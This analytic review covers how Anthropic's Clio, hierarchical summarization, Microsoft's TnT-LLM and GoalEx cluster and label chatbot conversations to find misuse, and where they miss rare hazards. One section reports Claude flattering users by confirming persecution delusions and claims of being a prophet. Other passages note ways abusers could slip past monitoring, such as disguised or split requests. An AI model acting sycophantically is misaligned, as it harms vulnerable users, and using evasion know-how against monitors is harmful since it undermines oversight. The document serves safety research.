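In an ordinary run, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. A model then reads the remaining descriptions and removes any cluster that reveals private information. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it skips both steps. A few authorized staff can see the results and trace them to individual accounts.

A group of 15 conversations from two accounts might never appear in an ordinary run, even if k-means gave it its own cluster and Claude labelled it perfectly. In a safety run it would remain visible, and the staff can also open the conversations to check an alarming label.

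Safety runs cover Claude.ai conversations and some traffic from Anthropic's API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. They exclude certain accounts, including those of trusted organizations whose data Anthropic has agreed not to keep. A safety run would therefore miss a new hazard that arose inside one of those organizations.

Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts that appear in a suspicious cluster. Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio's output as leads that need further checking. That is sensible, given that 3% of conversations are in the wrong cluster. An automatic ban based on a cluster of 1,000 conversations could hit the users behind about 30 that had nothing to do with the abuse.

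### Networks of accounts

Clio's clearest successes involve many accounts doing the same thing. Tamkin and colleagues report that in late September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam. Clio had put their conversations in one large cluster, in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, since plenty of honest businesses want keywords. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them, and removed them.

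In a second case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic's rules prohibit this content, but the company generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were acting together. In a third case, heavy traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude without permission.

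Clustering is well suited to detecting this kind of abuse because accounts that run the same script produce very similar summaries, which k-means is likely to group together. Changing a few words in each message doesn't help the spammer much, because Clio compares meanings. Tamkin and colleagues say that several of the networks used formats that simpler text-matching tools would have missed.

In all three cases, Clio found unnoticed examples of abuses that Anthropic already prohibited, so it did not identify a new kind of harm. The team doesn't say how many accounts were involved or how many other suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, so readers can't work out how much staff time a typical discovery takes.

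Later cases are harder to attribute to Clio alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 social media accounts to promote its clients' political messages. Claude wrote posts and decided when each account should like, share, comment on or ignore posts by real people. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users.

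Anthropic called this its most novel case, and it comes closer to a new hazard than the spam networks do. Using a language model to direct a whole group of fake accounts was much less familiar than political influence campaigns themselves. The company credits a combination of Clio, classifiers and a method called hierarchical summarization for this case and several others, including job scams and malware by a novice programmer. It doesn't say which tool produced the first lead in any of them.

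### Watching a launch and an election

Anthropic also used Clio to look for problems it hadn't foreseen. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer with the mouse and keyboard. The company had tested for risks beforehand but assumed it had missed some, so Tamkin and colleagues had Claude pick out conversations in which the model was operating a computer, then ran Clio on them. Staff used the results to improve safety measures and act against some accounts, but the published account identifies no specific harm they discovered this way.

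*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a different method that Anthropic used to monitor the same feature. A model summarizes each interaction, then typically reads hundreds of summaries from one user and writes a report on that user's overall behavior. For example, a request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or from someone faking clicks on advertisements, and only a longer record of the user's activity would show which.

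The monitoring model works from a written list of harms, but it is also instructed to flag clearly harmful behavior that the list doesn't describe. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover. This shows that a model can report a gap in its instructions after reading one user's activity, before there are enough similar cases to form a cluster. The danger was obvious, though, so the example isn't evidence that the method can identify an unfamiliar harm.

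Sumers and colleagues present the two methods as complementary, since Clio looks for patterns across many users and hierarchical summarization examines individual users. Anthropic had divided the work this way by August 2025, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). It used Clio to measure how people were using Claude and to inform the design of safeguards, and it used hierarchical summarization to look for suspicious accounts. Other staff studied signs such as sudden jumps in an account's activity and watched forums where people discuss misuse.

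In the months before the 2024 US general election, another period of uncertainty, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations that had passed its screening question about US politics. Staff looked through the clusters for new kinds of harm. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. When a cluster looked suspicious, staff often ran Clio again on a narrower set of conversations, then read some conversations and removed accounts where necessary.

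Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited. So a search for unknown harms mostly found violations of an existing rule. There may have been little else to find, or other harms may have been too rare to form clusters. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

### Where concern scores and classifiers disagree

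Anthropic runs classifiers that flag conversations for particular violations. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for the classifiers' mistakes in a sample of 500,000 conversations from October 31 to November 13, 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation a concern score, and the team then calculated each cluster's average score and the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

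The two figures usually rose and fell together. Their Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, was 0.71 (1 would be a perfect upward line), so a straight line accounts for about half of the variation between clusters. Some of the rest comes from clusters where the concern scores and the classifiers disagree. These clusters are useful because a high concern score with few flags suggests that the classifiers are missing something, and a low score with many flags suggests false alarms.

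| Conversations | What the classifiers did | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often failed to flag them | Missed violations |
| "Write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content" | Flagged 60% | Missed violations |
| "Engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes" | Flagged 31% | Missed violations |
| Advice on résumés and job applications | Often flagged them | False alarms |
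| Programming questions related to security or networking | Flagged several clusters | False alarms |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures | Often flagged them | False alarms |

Résumés may have raised false alarms because they are full of personal details, which can look like an attempt to track someone. The Dungeons & Dragons conversations may have done so because they list weapons, attacks and damage. When false alarms form a cluster, the team can see a problem to fix, whereas a person reading only one might dismiss it as an oddity.

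Of the results in this comparison, the one for translations comes closest to a discovery. Sexually explicit content was already on the list of violations, but the classifiers often missed it when the user asked for a translation. The analysts didn't have to suspect a problem with translations beforehand, because the cluster stood out.

Some conversations in each cluster may have been acceptable, so the rates of 60% and 31% don't mean that the other 40% and 69% were unnoticed violations. Even when a classifier misses a harmful request, Claude may refuse it or another safeguard may stop it.

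This comparison also depends on Claude's concern score being correct. If neither Claude nor the classifiers recognize a harm, both figures are low and the cluster looks safe. For example, a user might ask how to keep the peace with a partner who controls all their money. Because the message contains no explicit threat or illegal request, a model could easily rate it as harmless relationship advice, and a classifier for violence or sexual content would have nothing to flag.

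Averaging can also hide high concern scores. If 18 conversations in a cluster of 100 have a concern score of 5 and the rest have a score of 1, the average is only 1.72. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters below 1.75 out of their published chart to make it easier to read. An analyst who sorted clusters by the number of high scores instead of by average would be more likely to notice those 18 conversations.

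### Rare behavior

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse, even when the consequences could be serious, and that it cannot prove that a behavior is absent. A summary may miss sarcasm or slang, k-means handles unusual topics badly, and people may deliberately disguise what they are doing. Someone could also split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and send them to several companies' models.

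These limits are serious for hazard finding, but some negative results are still informative. If thousands of accounts were running the same scam, several runs with suitable questions would probably reveal it. Failing to find a cluster is much weaker evidence that a harm occurring only a few dozen times is absent. Anthropic could measure how many conversations it takes for a harm to become visible by adding different numbers of artificial harmful conversations to real traffic and checking when they appear in a label. Tamkin and colleagues report no such test, and publishing its results would give spammers the information that the company protects by keeping k secret.

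One way around the problem is to screen the conversations first and cluster only the relevant ones. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this with 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025 to find out how often talking to Claude might distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations irrelevant to these questions, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of problem and described the behavior. K-means grouped the descriptions. Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample.

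Sharma and colleagues built 132 cluster descriptions from 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe distortion, on average about 55 per description. In one cluster, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. In another, it agreed that users were prophets, gods or chosen ones. The descriptions include emphatic replies such as "CONFIRMED".

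This is the most detailed safety finding from Clio so far, and its labels are specific enough to act on. However, Sharma and colleagues cite earlier reports linking long chatbot conversations with delusions as a reason for the study. The clustering identified the forms a suspected hazard took, and the classifiers measured how often it occurred. The screening would probably have removed any harm outside the researchers' chosen topics, and it deliberately excluded conversations in which the user had malicious intent.

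The checks on the classifiers were only moderately demanding. More than 95% of Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. The scale has only four levels, so a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. The screening step before clustering dropped slightly more than 10% of conversations with any moderate or severe rating.

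### How the question shapes the finding

An earlier Clio study, which Anthropic published in June 2025, had more reassuring results about personal conversations. It found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counseling conversations, typically for safety reasons. Users' messages also tended to become more positive as conversations went on, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was not reinforcing negative patterns.

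The later results suggest that some users may well sound happier by the end of a conversation because they were told that they are a prophet, or that they were right about a conspiracy all along. In a separate analysis of user feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for these problems received more thumbs-up ratings than average. The two studies covered different periods and probably different models, so they don't directly contradict each other. But an analyst who measured only users' mood could have counted some of the most worrying conversations as successes.

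A research question that doesn't mention harm can also expose a problem. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) extracted 3,307 values from what Claude said in hundreds of thousands of conversations, without starting from a fixed list, and organized them into a taxonomy. Most fitted Anthropic's aims, but there were rare clusters for "dominance" and "amorality".

Anthropic thinks these most likely came from jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety training. If so, grouping conversations by Claude's values could help detect jailbreaks with new wording, because the model may behave similarly however a user disguises the request. This is a promising way to find hazards, since the analysts were not looking for jailbreaks when they chose the question.

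Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applies the same approach to AI agents, which can take actions as well as write text. It covers 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for how independently the agent was acting. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores, much as it had done with concern scores in 2024.

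One of the riskiest clusters, with an average risk of 6.0 and an average autonomy of 8.0, involved hiding code that steals access keys inside normal-looking software. Another, with a risk of 4.8, involved moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest clusters came from safety tests and not real attacks, but it could not tell from individual tool calls, and the cluster labels don't show which they were.

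Unlike the safety runs, this study excluded clusters with too few tool calls or customers, so a dangerous new use of agents that started with a few customers would at first be missing from the published results.

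## Microsoft's TnT-LLM: writing the categories first

Clio groups conversations and then names the groups. In TnT-LLM, which Wan and colleagues at Microsoft published in March 2024, a language model first reads a sample of summaries and writes a list of categories, and a model then assigns texts to those categories. The name stands for taxonomy generation and text classification, the system's two phases.

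Because a model defines the categories in words, they don't depend on which texts lie close together in an embedding. A category can capture a difference that embeddings tend to blur, such as whether a user wants a fact or advice. But the model writes the list from a sample, and the list then stays fixed, so a harm the model leaves out has no category later.

### Writing the taxonomy in batches

An analyst first gives the model a goal, such as describing users' intentions, and the number of categories to produce. The model then works through four steps.

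1. Summarize. The model condenses each conversation to a target length, such as 20 words, and keeps what matters for the goal. A cheap model can do this.
2. Draft. A stronger model reads a first batch of 200 summaries and writes a taxonomy, with a name and a short description for each category.
3. Update. The model reads the current taxonomy alongside the next 200 summaries. It judges how well the categories fit, lists problems and rewrites the taxonomy. It repeats this for every further batch.
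4. Review. A last prompt checks the format and quality of the result.

Clio's facet question also shapes its summaries, but k-means then groups them using only distances. In TnT-LLM, the model sets the boundaries between categories with the goal instruction in its prompt.

Suppose the first draft of the taxonomy contains "Get information", "Write text" and "Get advice". The next batch includes summaries of 30 translation requests and of one message from a user whose partner controls all their money. The model will probably add a category for translation, because 30 summaries fit the draft badly. The message about money fits "Get advice" well enough that it is unlikely to lead to a new category.

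In their main experiment, Wan and colleagues generated each taxonomy from roughly 5,750 conversations, split into 29 batches. The model drafts the taxonomy from the first batch and updates it with each of the other 28. At each update it sees the current taxonomy and the new batch, but none of the earlier summaries. If 29 conversations involve the same unlisted harm and are spread evenly across the batches, the model sees each one among 199 others and can never compare two of them. K-means processes all 29 together and may well group them if their summaries are similar. In TnT-LLM, evidence for a small category builds up only if the model adds something about it to the taxonomy the first time it sees an example.

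The limit on the number of categories makes this harder. Wan and colleagues asked for 10 intent categories and 25 topic categories, which they call domains. Once the list is full, the model has to merge or drop a category to make room for another. GPT-3.5 Turbo often failed to do this and kept exceeding the limit. It finished only 4 of 10 runs for intents and 1 of 10 for topics, while GPT-4 finished all of them.

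The team ran the procedure ten times and kept the taxonomy that did best on a separate set of conversations, as judged by a language model. This selection probably also disfavors categories for rare hazards. A taxonomy that uses one of its ten categories for something that appears once in a thousand conversations has only nine left for the rest, so it is likely to do worse on a typical batch.

A later application suggests that updates may change the list less than expected. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used TnT-LLM to sort the techniques of Ash, a mental health chatbot. The model wrote 13 categories after the first batch and still had 13 after 15 updates. Its rating of how well they fitted rose only from 92 to 94.

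Hull and colleagues treat this as a sign that the categories are stable. That is plausible, because they drew each batch evenly from 70 k-means clusters, so the first batch already covered the full range of material. But a model that tends to keep whatever list it receives would produce the same result. Starting from several deliberately different first batches would help separate the two explanations.

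### Gradient descent as an analogy

Wan and colleagues compare the updates to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. A program measures the error of the current settings on a small batch of examples, calculates which change to the settings would reduce it fastest, and takes a small step in that direction. It then moves on to the next batch. In symbols,

Θ_(m+1) = Θ_m − η∇L(Θ_m)

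where Θ_m is the settings after m steps, L is the error, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η controls the size of the step.

In the analogy, the settings are the taxonomy. The error comes from a mixture model, which treats each text as a point drawn from one of several overlapping clusters. Each cluster k has a center μ_k, a spread Σ_k and a weight w_k for how common it is. A category's name plays the part of the center, and its description plays the part of the spread. The error for a text x is

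−log( w_1 N(x; μ_1, Σ_1) + w_2 N(x; μ_2, Σ_2) + … )

where N is the bell-shaped curve that gives the probability density at x. The error is small when some category fits the text well.

The comparison describes the sequence of steps well, but TnT-LLM never calculates this error or its slope. Instead, the model writes an assessment of how well the categories fit and then edits the list. Wan and colleagues assume that the model adjusts the step size and cluster weights implicitly, so neither has a value to inspect.

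This difference matters for unusual texts. In a real mixture model, a text with a density of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the error, while one with a density of 0.000001 adds about 13.8, so a conversation that fits nowhere counts six times as much as one that fits reasonably well. A language model doesn't have to follow this arithmetic and can easily ignore one odd summary out of 200.

Some experimental evidence also counts against taking the analogy literally. Wan and colleagues borrowed it from methods that improve a prompt by having a model criticize the results and rewrite the prompt. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested those methods with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. They deliberately based the criticism on wrong answers, which should have led to worse prompts if it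 worked like a gradient, but they found no significant drop in accuracy.

Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the rewriting usually improved general instructions, such as telling the model to reason step by step, and rarely used a lesson from any particular question. They didn't test taxonomies, but if TnT-LLM's updates behave similarly, the updates would clarify descriptions well but respond poorly to a single strange conversation.

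### Adding levels

The basic procedure produces a flat list. To add a level, an analyst assigns the sampled texts to the categories and reruns the drafting and updating steps inside each category. This builds the hierarchy from the top down, unlike Clio, which builds up from its base clusters.

Rerunning the method within a category can make a rare harm easier to see. If a harm appears in 0.1% of conversations, only about one in five batches of 200 contains an example. If all of those conversations go into an advice category that holds 10% of the sample, the harm makes up 1% of that category, and a batch of 200 from it contains two examples on average. Another level down, the harm might be common enough to get its own category. This works only if the conversations containing the harm are grouped together, and conversations about a violent partner could easily divide among advice, letter writing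 and small talk.

Wan and colleagues mention nesting as a natural extension but report experiments only with flat lists. Shah, White and colleagues (2023) tried two levels in an earlier Microsoft report with several of the same authors, *Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies*. They asked for both levels in a single prompt, with at most five subcategories under each category. The upper level was fairly consistent between models, and the lower one varied more. Keeping the upper level fixed made the lower one more consistent.

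The lower level sometimes picked out quite specific behavior, which is the kind of detail needed to find hazards. For example, "Look for review" appeared repeatedly under "Information Retrieval", and the team found several requests for restaurant or film reviews in the data. However, Shah and colleagues found it useful to remove or merge subcategories with fewer than a minimum number of examples. This keeps a taxonomy tidy for measuring common uses, but an analyst looking for new hazards would want to read the small subcategories before deleting them.

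### Training a small classifier

Once the taxonomy is final, GPT-4 labels a larger sample of conversations, giving each one a main category and any others that apply. Wan and colleagues then use these labels to train a much smaller program, which can label the remaining conversations quickly and cheaply. The training set in their experiment contained about 28,900 conversations.

The small classifier works with embeddings. In its simplest form, logistic regression, it has a set of weights for each category. It multiplies the numbers in a text's embedding by those weights and adds them up to get a score s for each category. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

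P(category k) = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_K))

where K is the number of categories. Training adjusts the weights until the most probable category usually matches GPT-4's label.

An invented example with three categories shows why such a classifier cannot propose a new one.

| Text | Scores | Information | Advice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles the training examples for "Information" | 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
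| Resembles nothing in the training data | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 37% | 33% | 30% |

The probabilities always add up to 100% over the categories that existed when training began. The most probable category for both texts is "Information". Adding an "Other" category helps somewhat, but the classifier can only learn to recognize texts like the ones GPT-4 put there, and a new kind of harm may not resemble those either.

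Analysts could collect the texts whose highest probability is low and run the taxonomy-writing phase on them. Wan and colleagues don't test this, and analysts would need to check the probabilities first. Hull and colleagues also trained logistic regression on a language model's labels, with one classifier per technique. The raw probabilities implied that Ash used grounding exercises in 27.8% of conversation segments, but the rate in a labelled sample was 8.5%. The team had given rare techniques extra weight during training, which inflates their probabilities. After a correction, the estimate was 8.3%. A text unlike anything in the training data can also get a high probability by accident, so this method would find only some of the new material.

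Calculating an embedding and a few weighted sums takes far less computation than having a large model read a conversation, so the gain in scale was large in 2023, when GPT-4 was slow and expensive. Since then, cheaper language models have made the small classifier less necessary. In its Semantic Telemetry project, Microsoft creates categories by the same generate, update and review steps, then prompts a language model to apply them. It runs these prompt-based classifiers on hundreds of millions of sampled Bing Chat conversations each week.

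In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) also had a language model label prompts directly. They used GPT-4.1 mini to classify 175,274 prompts sent to M365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, during one week in February 2026. To make the categories, they ran TnT-LLM on the public WildChat conversations and merged the result with a list from product managers. The managers' list made the categories relevant to office work, but neither source came directly from what Copilot users typed.

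About 8% of the Copilot prompts, or 14,000, were labeled "ambiguous/other", but Microsoft's privacy rules prevented anyone from reading them. The researchers received only totals covering at least five users from five organizations. An automated second pass could still have looked for patterns in these prompts, since a language model, unlike logistic regression, can suggest new categories if asked.

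### The Bing Chat experiment

Wan and colleagues tested TnT-LLM on conversations that people had between August 6 and October 14, 2023 with Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. After filtering, they had 9,592 conversations for the taxonomy phase and 48,160 for the classifier phase. About half were in English.

Coverage was above 99.5% for both intents and topics, so fewer than ten of the roughly 1,900 test conversations ended up in "Other" for each taxonomy. High coverage alone doesn't show that a taxonomy is good, because broad categories fit almost anything. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, GPT-4 assigned all 16,987 search queries and chat requests to five categories, such as "Learn" and "Create".

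Wan and colleagues compared TnT-LLM with embed-and-cluster methods, for which they grouped the conversations with k-means, using two embedding networks, and had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo label the clusters. Each method produced the same number of categories. Three of the paper's authors rated the results on 200 English conversations without knowing which method had produced which label. For each conversation, they chose between its assigned label and a random label from the same taxonomy. They also judged whether the assigned label suited the goal.

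TnT-LLM with GPT-4 did best in most comparisons. Clustering with GPT-4 labels was about as accurate as TnT-LLM with GPT-3.5 Turbo for topics, but it did poorly for intents. Wan and colleagues explain that an embedding easily captures a conversation's subject, while recognizing what the user wants takes more reasoning.

That explanation seems right, but the clustering methods were at a disadvantage because they grouped embeddings of the conversations themselves and summarized a sample from each cluster only afterwards, to write the labels. Clio embeds summaries that already answer a question, for example about the user's request, so the experiment doesn't show that a system like Clio would do badly on intents. The rating task was also fairly easy, since a random alternative is usually obviously wrong. With ten intents, the category most easily confused with the right one comes up only one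 time in nine.

People often disagreed about these judgements. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. If two raters agree on 60% of cases and would agree on 20% by chance, kappa is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.5.

| Judgement | People with each other, average per pair | GPT-4 with the majority of people |
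|---|---|---|
| Which intent label is more accurate | 0.477 | 0.558 |
| Which topic label is more accurate | 0.484 | 0.578 |
| Whether an intent label suits the goal | 0.481 | 0.520 |
| Whether a topic label suits the goal | 0.399 | 0.288 |
| Main intent of a conversation | 0.559 | 0.572 |
| Main topic of a conversation | 0.624 | 0.695 |
| All intents that apply | 0.427 | 0.271 |
| All topics that apply | 0.467 | 0.102 |

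GPT-4 agreed with the majority more than people agreed with each other on five of the eight judgements. The comparison favors GPT-4, because it was compared with a majority vote, which cancels out some individual mistakes, while each person was compared with one other person. When asked for every label that applied, GPT-4 gave many more than people did. The extra labels may be useful for hazards, since a second label could record the violent partner in a conversation whose main purpose is writing a letter, but someone would have to sort through the false ones.

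The small classifiers did about as well as GPT-4. Wan and colleagues compared both with human labels on 400 English conversations.

| Classifier | Accuracy, intents | Macro F1, intents | Accuracy, topics | Macro F1, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.655 | 0.640 | 0.638 | 0.603 |
| Logistic regression | 0.658 | 0.639 | 0.640 | 0.573 |
| Small neural network | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.650 | 0.583 |
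| LightGBM (many small decision trees) | 0.642 | 0.536 | 0.560 | 0.476 |

On intents, logistic regression beat GPT-4 by about one conversation out of 400. Both disagreed with the human label roughly a third of the time, partly because even people found the borders between categories unclear.

Macro F1 is more informative than accuracy for rare categories because it gives every category equal weight. It averages the F1 scores of all the categories, each of which combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true members that the classifier finds. All three small classifiers had a lower macro F1 than GPT-4 on topics, although two had slightly higher accuracy, so they probably did worse on the smaller categories. If one of those categories were a newly discovered hazard, a small classifier trained to track it could miss many of the cases.

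Logistic regression also matched GPT-4's labels more often on English conversations than on non-English ones. With the better embedding network, it matched the intent labels on 76.3% of English conversations and 72.5% of the others. With the weaker network, it matched the topic labels on 71.1% and 55.3%, respectively.

These results come from 2023 models, so newer ones would probably score higher. Researchers still use TnT-LLM as a baseline for newer methods, as in *SC-Taxo* (2026).

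### What the content filter removed

The experiment did not test whether TnT-LLM could find hazards. Before writing any categories, Wan and colleagues filtered out every conversation with harmful or inappropriate content, so that neither raters nor later analyses would encounter it. This reduced the samples from 60,000 conversations to 57,752, or by almost 4%. The removed conversations would have been a natural place to start looking for hazards.

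Some harmful conversations may have remained, because a filter can miss harms its designers didn't anticipate. Those conversations are of most interest here, but the published categories would not reveal them. Three invented messages show which categories they would probably fall into.

| Message | Likely intent | Likely topic |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks how to stop making a partner so angry that he throws things | General Solution and Advice Seeking | Personal Counseling and Emotional Support |
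| A user asks for a text message in which a grandchild urgently needs money | Content Creation and Storytelling Requests | Art, Design and Creativity |
| A user asks how long someone can safely go without eating | Fact-Based Information Seeking | Health and Wellness |

Each label is reasonable, and all three messages would count toward coverage. None of the 35 categories describes a harm, since the goal was to learn what people wanted and what they were talking about. An analyst could give TnT-LLM a different goal, such as describing ways a conversation might lead to someone getting hurt, and run it on unfiltered data, but the experiment provides no evidence of how well this would work.

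Coverage would still be a poor measure of success. Shah and colleagues suggest adding categories if more than about 5% of texts fall under "Other". In a sample of 10,000 conversations, that could leave up to 500 unexplained. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, don't report coverage because some texts in their software engineering data belong under "Other".

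### The feedback loop and the human check

Shah and colleagues warned in September 2023 that using a language model to write a taxonomy and then apply it could create a feedback loop. The model can repeat its mistakes from one step in the next, so the results look consistent. If GPT-4 reads a message about a controlling partner as ordinary relationship advice, it won't write a category for coercive control. It will label the message as advice, and will probably approve that label if asked to check it.

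The TnT-LLM experiment is partly vulnerable to this problem. For the larger multilingual test sets, GPT-4 rated the taxonomies and also supplied the labels that Wan and colleagues used to evaluate the small classifiers. They limited the risk by first comparing GPT-4 with people on smaller samples, and by lightly editing the taxonomies by hand before the classifier phase.

Shah and colleagues proposed a more thorough human check. They gave GPT-4 1,000 Bing Chat conversations from May and June 2023 and asked for four to six categories of intent. Two researchers merged three versions of the result into one. Two other people then independently categorized ten conversation segments and agreed on only three. They still disagreed on 60% of ten new segments.

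The disagreements came mainly from guessing at users' motives. When a user asked whether Washington State has an income tax, one person tended to choose "Learning" instead of "Information Retrieval", reasoning that the user might be studying the subject. The researchers had GPT-4 clarify the definitions and add examples of what did not belong in each category, and disagreement fell to 20%.

The team then tested the revised taxonomy on 124 other conversations. Two people agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.76, and GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people with a kappa of 0.72. GPT-4 labelled the conversations five times, and the runs agreed with a kappa of 0.85. Shah and colleagues concluded that where the labels differed, GPT-4's were better than the human ones, because GPT-4 was consistent and didn't speculate about motives.

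Consistency is weak evidence of correctness, since a model with a blind spot will repeat the same mistake. Avoiding speculation makes sense for counting intents, but someone looking for hazards often has to consider what a user might do next. If a user asks how to find out where a person lives, for example, the literal intent is only to retrieve information.

The human check mostly established that people could understand the categories and apply them in the same way. The assessors also considered whether anything was missing and saw no need for another intent. However, they saw so few conversations that they were unlikely to come across a rare intent. They also might not have noticed a gap, because people given a list of categories tend to look for the best match.

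Repeated runs on different samples can also help find gaps. Shah and colleagues ran each of three models ten times, each time on a random 80% of the data. Five categories appeared in most runs, which the team took as evidence of stability. But "Verify", for users who want to check a claim, appeared in two runs of each of the two open models, Mistral and Hermes, and in none of GPT-4's, so someone who used only GPT-4 would have missed it. When the goal is to find hazards, categories that appear in a few runs deserve at least as much attention as those that appear in nearly all.

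More recent projects also divide the work among several models. Hull and colleagues had models from two companies label the same 660 segments, and a person settled the disagreements. In a separate check of 55 cases, the classifiers marked 44 as containing a technique, and most of the clinicians agreed on 41 of those. These checks can find wrong labels, but they don't test whether the list is missing any techniques.

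*TACTICS* (2026), a method for choosing translation data, addresses missing categories more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the taxonomy, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 audits it for missing or vague rules, and Kimi K2.5, from another developer, assigns the labels. Using a separate model for labelling reduces the risk that one model's errors will confirm each other. But the two Claude models come from the same company and may overlook the same hazards, which would then still be missing from the taxonomy after the audit.

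## GoalEx: grouping by a stated goal

In TnT-LLM, an analyst states a goal, and a model rewrites a single list of categories with that goal in its prompt. *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) had already split this work into separate steps. In its method, GoalEx, one model suggests far more categories than the analyst needs, another checks each suggestion against every text, and a calculation decides which suggestions to keep. Working through the calculation by hand on a small example shows why a rare hazard tends to be left without a category.

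### One collection, several good groupings

A person can sort the same news articles by topic or country, and the same customer messages by mood or request. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the goal is to group comments about flawed machine-written summaries by what is wrong with the summary. Grouping the comments by topic would be useless for this goal, because a complaint about a fact missing from a sports summary would end up with every other complaint about sports summaries.

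Clustering embeddings tends to group texts by topic. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (Luo and Chatziafratis, 2026) helps explain why, using embeddings of 2,144 *New York Times* articles from five networks. A simple classifier could predict the country of the news from an article's embedding with 94 to 96% accuracy, but the embeddings did not cluster by country. The distance between two embeddings combines the differences in all their numbers, and the differences due to country are apparently too small to outweigh the others.

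GoalEx avoids the problem by not using embeddings at all. The goal goes into a prompt, and every later decision rests on plain-language descriptions.

### Propose, assign, select

To get candidate categories, Wang and colleagues fill up to 75% of a model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once) with randomly chosen texts. They add the goal and ask the model for eight category descriptions. They repeat this with other random texts until they have 30 to 50 candidates. Each description must be true or false of a single text, such as "conveys sadness".

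A model then answers yes or no to whether each candidate description is true of each text. With 1,024 texts and 30 candidates, it has to answer 30,720 questions, so this step takes a lot of compute for large collections. In most of their tests, Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to propose candidates and a small open model, Flan-T5-XL, to answer the questions.

This second stage has two advantages over Clio for finding hazards. Clio's labelling model reads at most 50 summaries from a cluster, whereas GoalEx tests a description on every text in the collection. GoalEx also allows a text to match several descriptions. The tenant who wants new locks because a violent former partner still has a key could match both "asks for help with a letter" and "mentions violence by a partner".

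The prompt tells the model to answer no whenever it is uncertain. This keeps doubtful matches out of the categories, but it works better for explicit statements than for hints. If a user mentions only that a partner controls all their money, the model could well answer no to "describes abuse by a partner".

In the last stage, a program selects K candidate descriptions, where the analyst chooses K. Ideally, each text matches exactly one selected description.

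### The selection worked by hand

For each text x, let m_x be the number of selected descriptions that are true of it. The text then adds a cost to the total loss:

- 1 if m_x = 0, because every category misses the text
- 0 if m_x = 1
- λ(m_x − 1) if m_x is more than 1, because categories overlap on the text

The analyst sets λ, the penalty for an overlap relative to a miss. Wang and colleagues mostly used 0.5, so two overlaps counted as much as one missed text. They lowered it to 0.3 for the two collections with the most categories.

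The GoalEx paper illustrates the method with five short texts and four candidate descriptions of emotions. In the table, 1 means the description is true of the text. The last two columns compare two selections of three descriptions, with λ at 0.5. Selection A is happiness, boredom and sadness, and selection B is happiness, sadness and strong emotion.

| Text | Happiness | Boredom | Sadness | Strong emotion | Cost under A | Cost under B |
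|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing interesting happened | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Peace of mind after yoga | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heartbroken and unable to sleep | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mildly gloomy because of rain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A girlfriend agreed to get married | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total loss | | | | | 0 | 2 |

Selection A is perfect because every text matches exactly one description. Selection B misses the first text and covers two others twice. The two remaining ways of choosing three descriptions each have a loss of 1.5.

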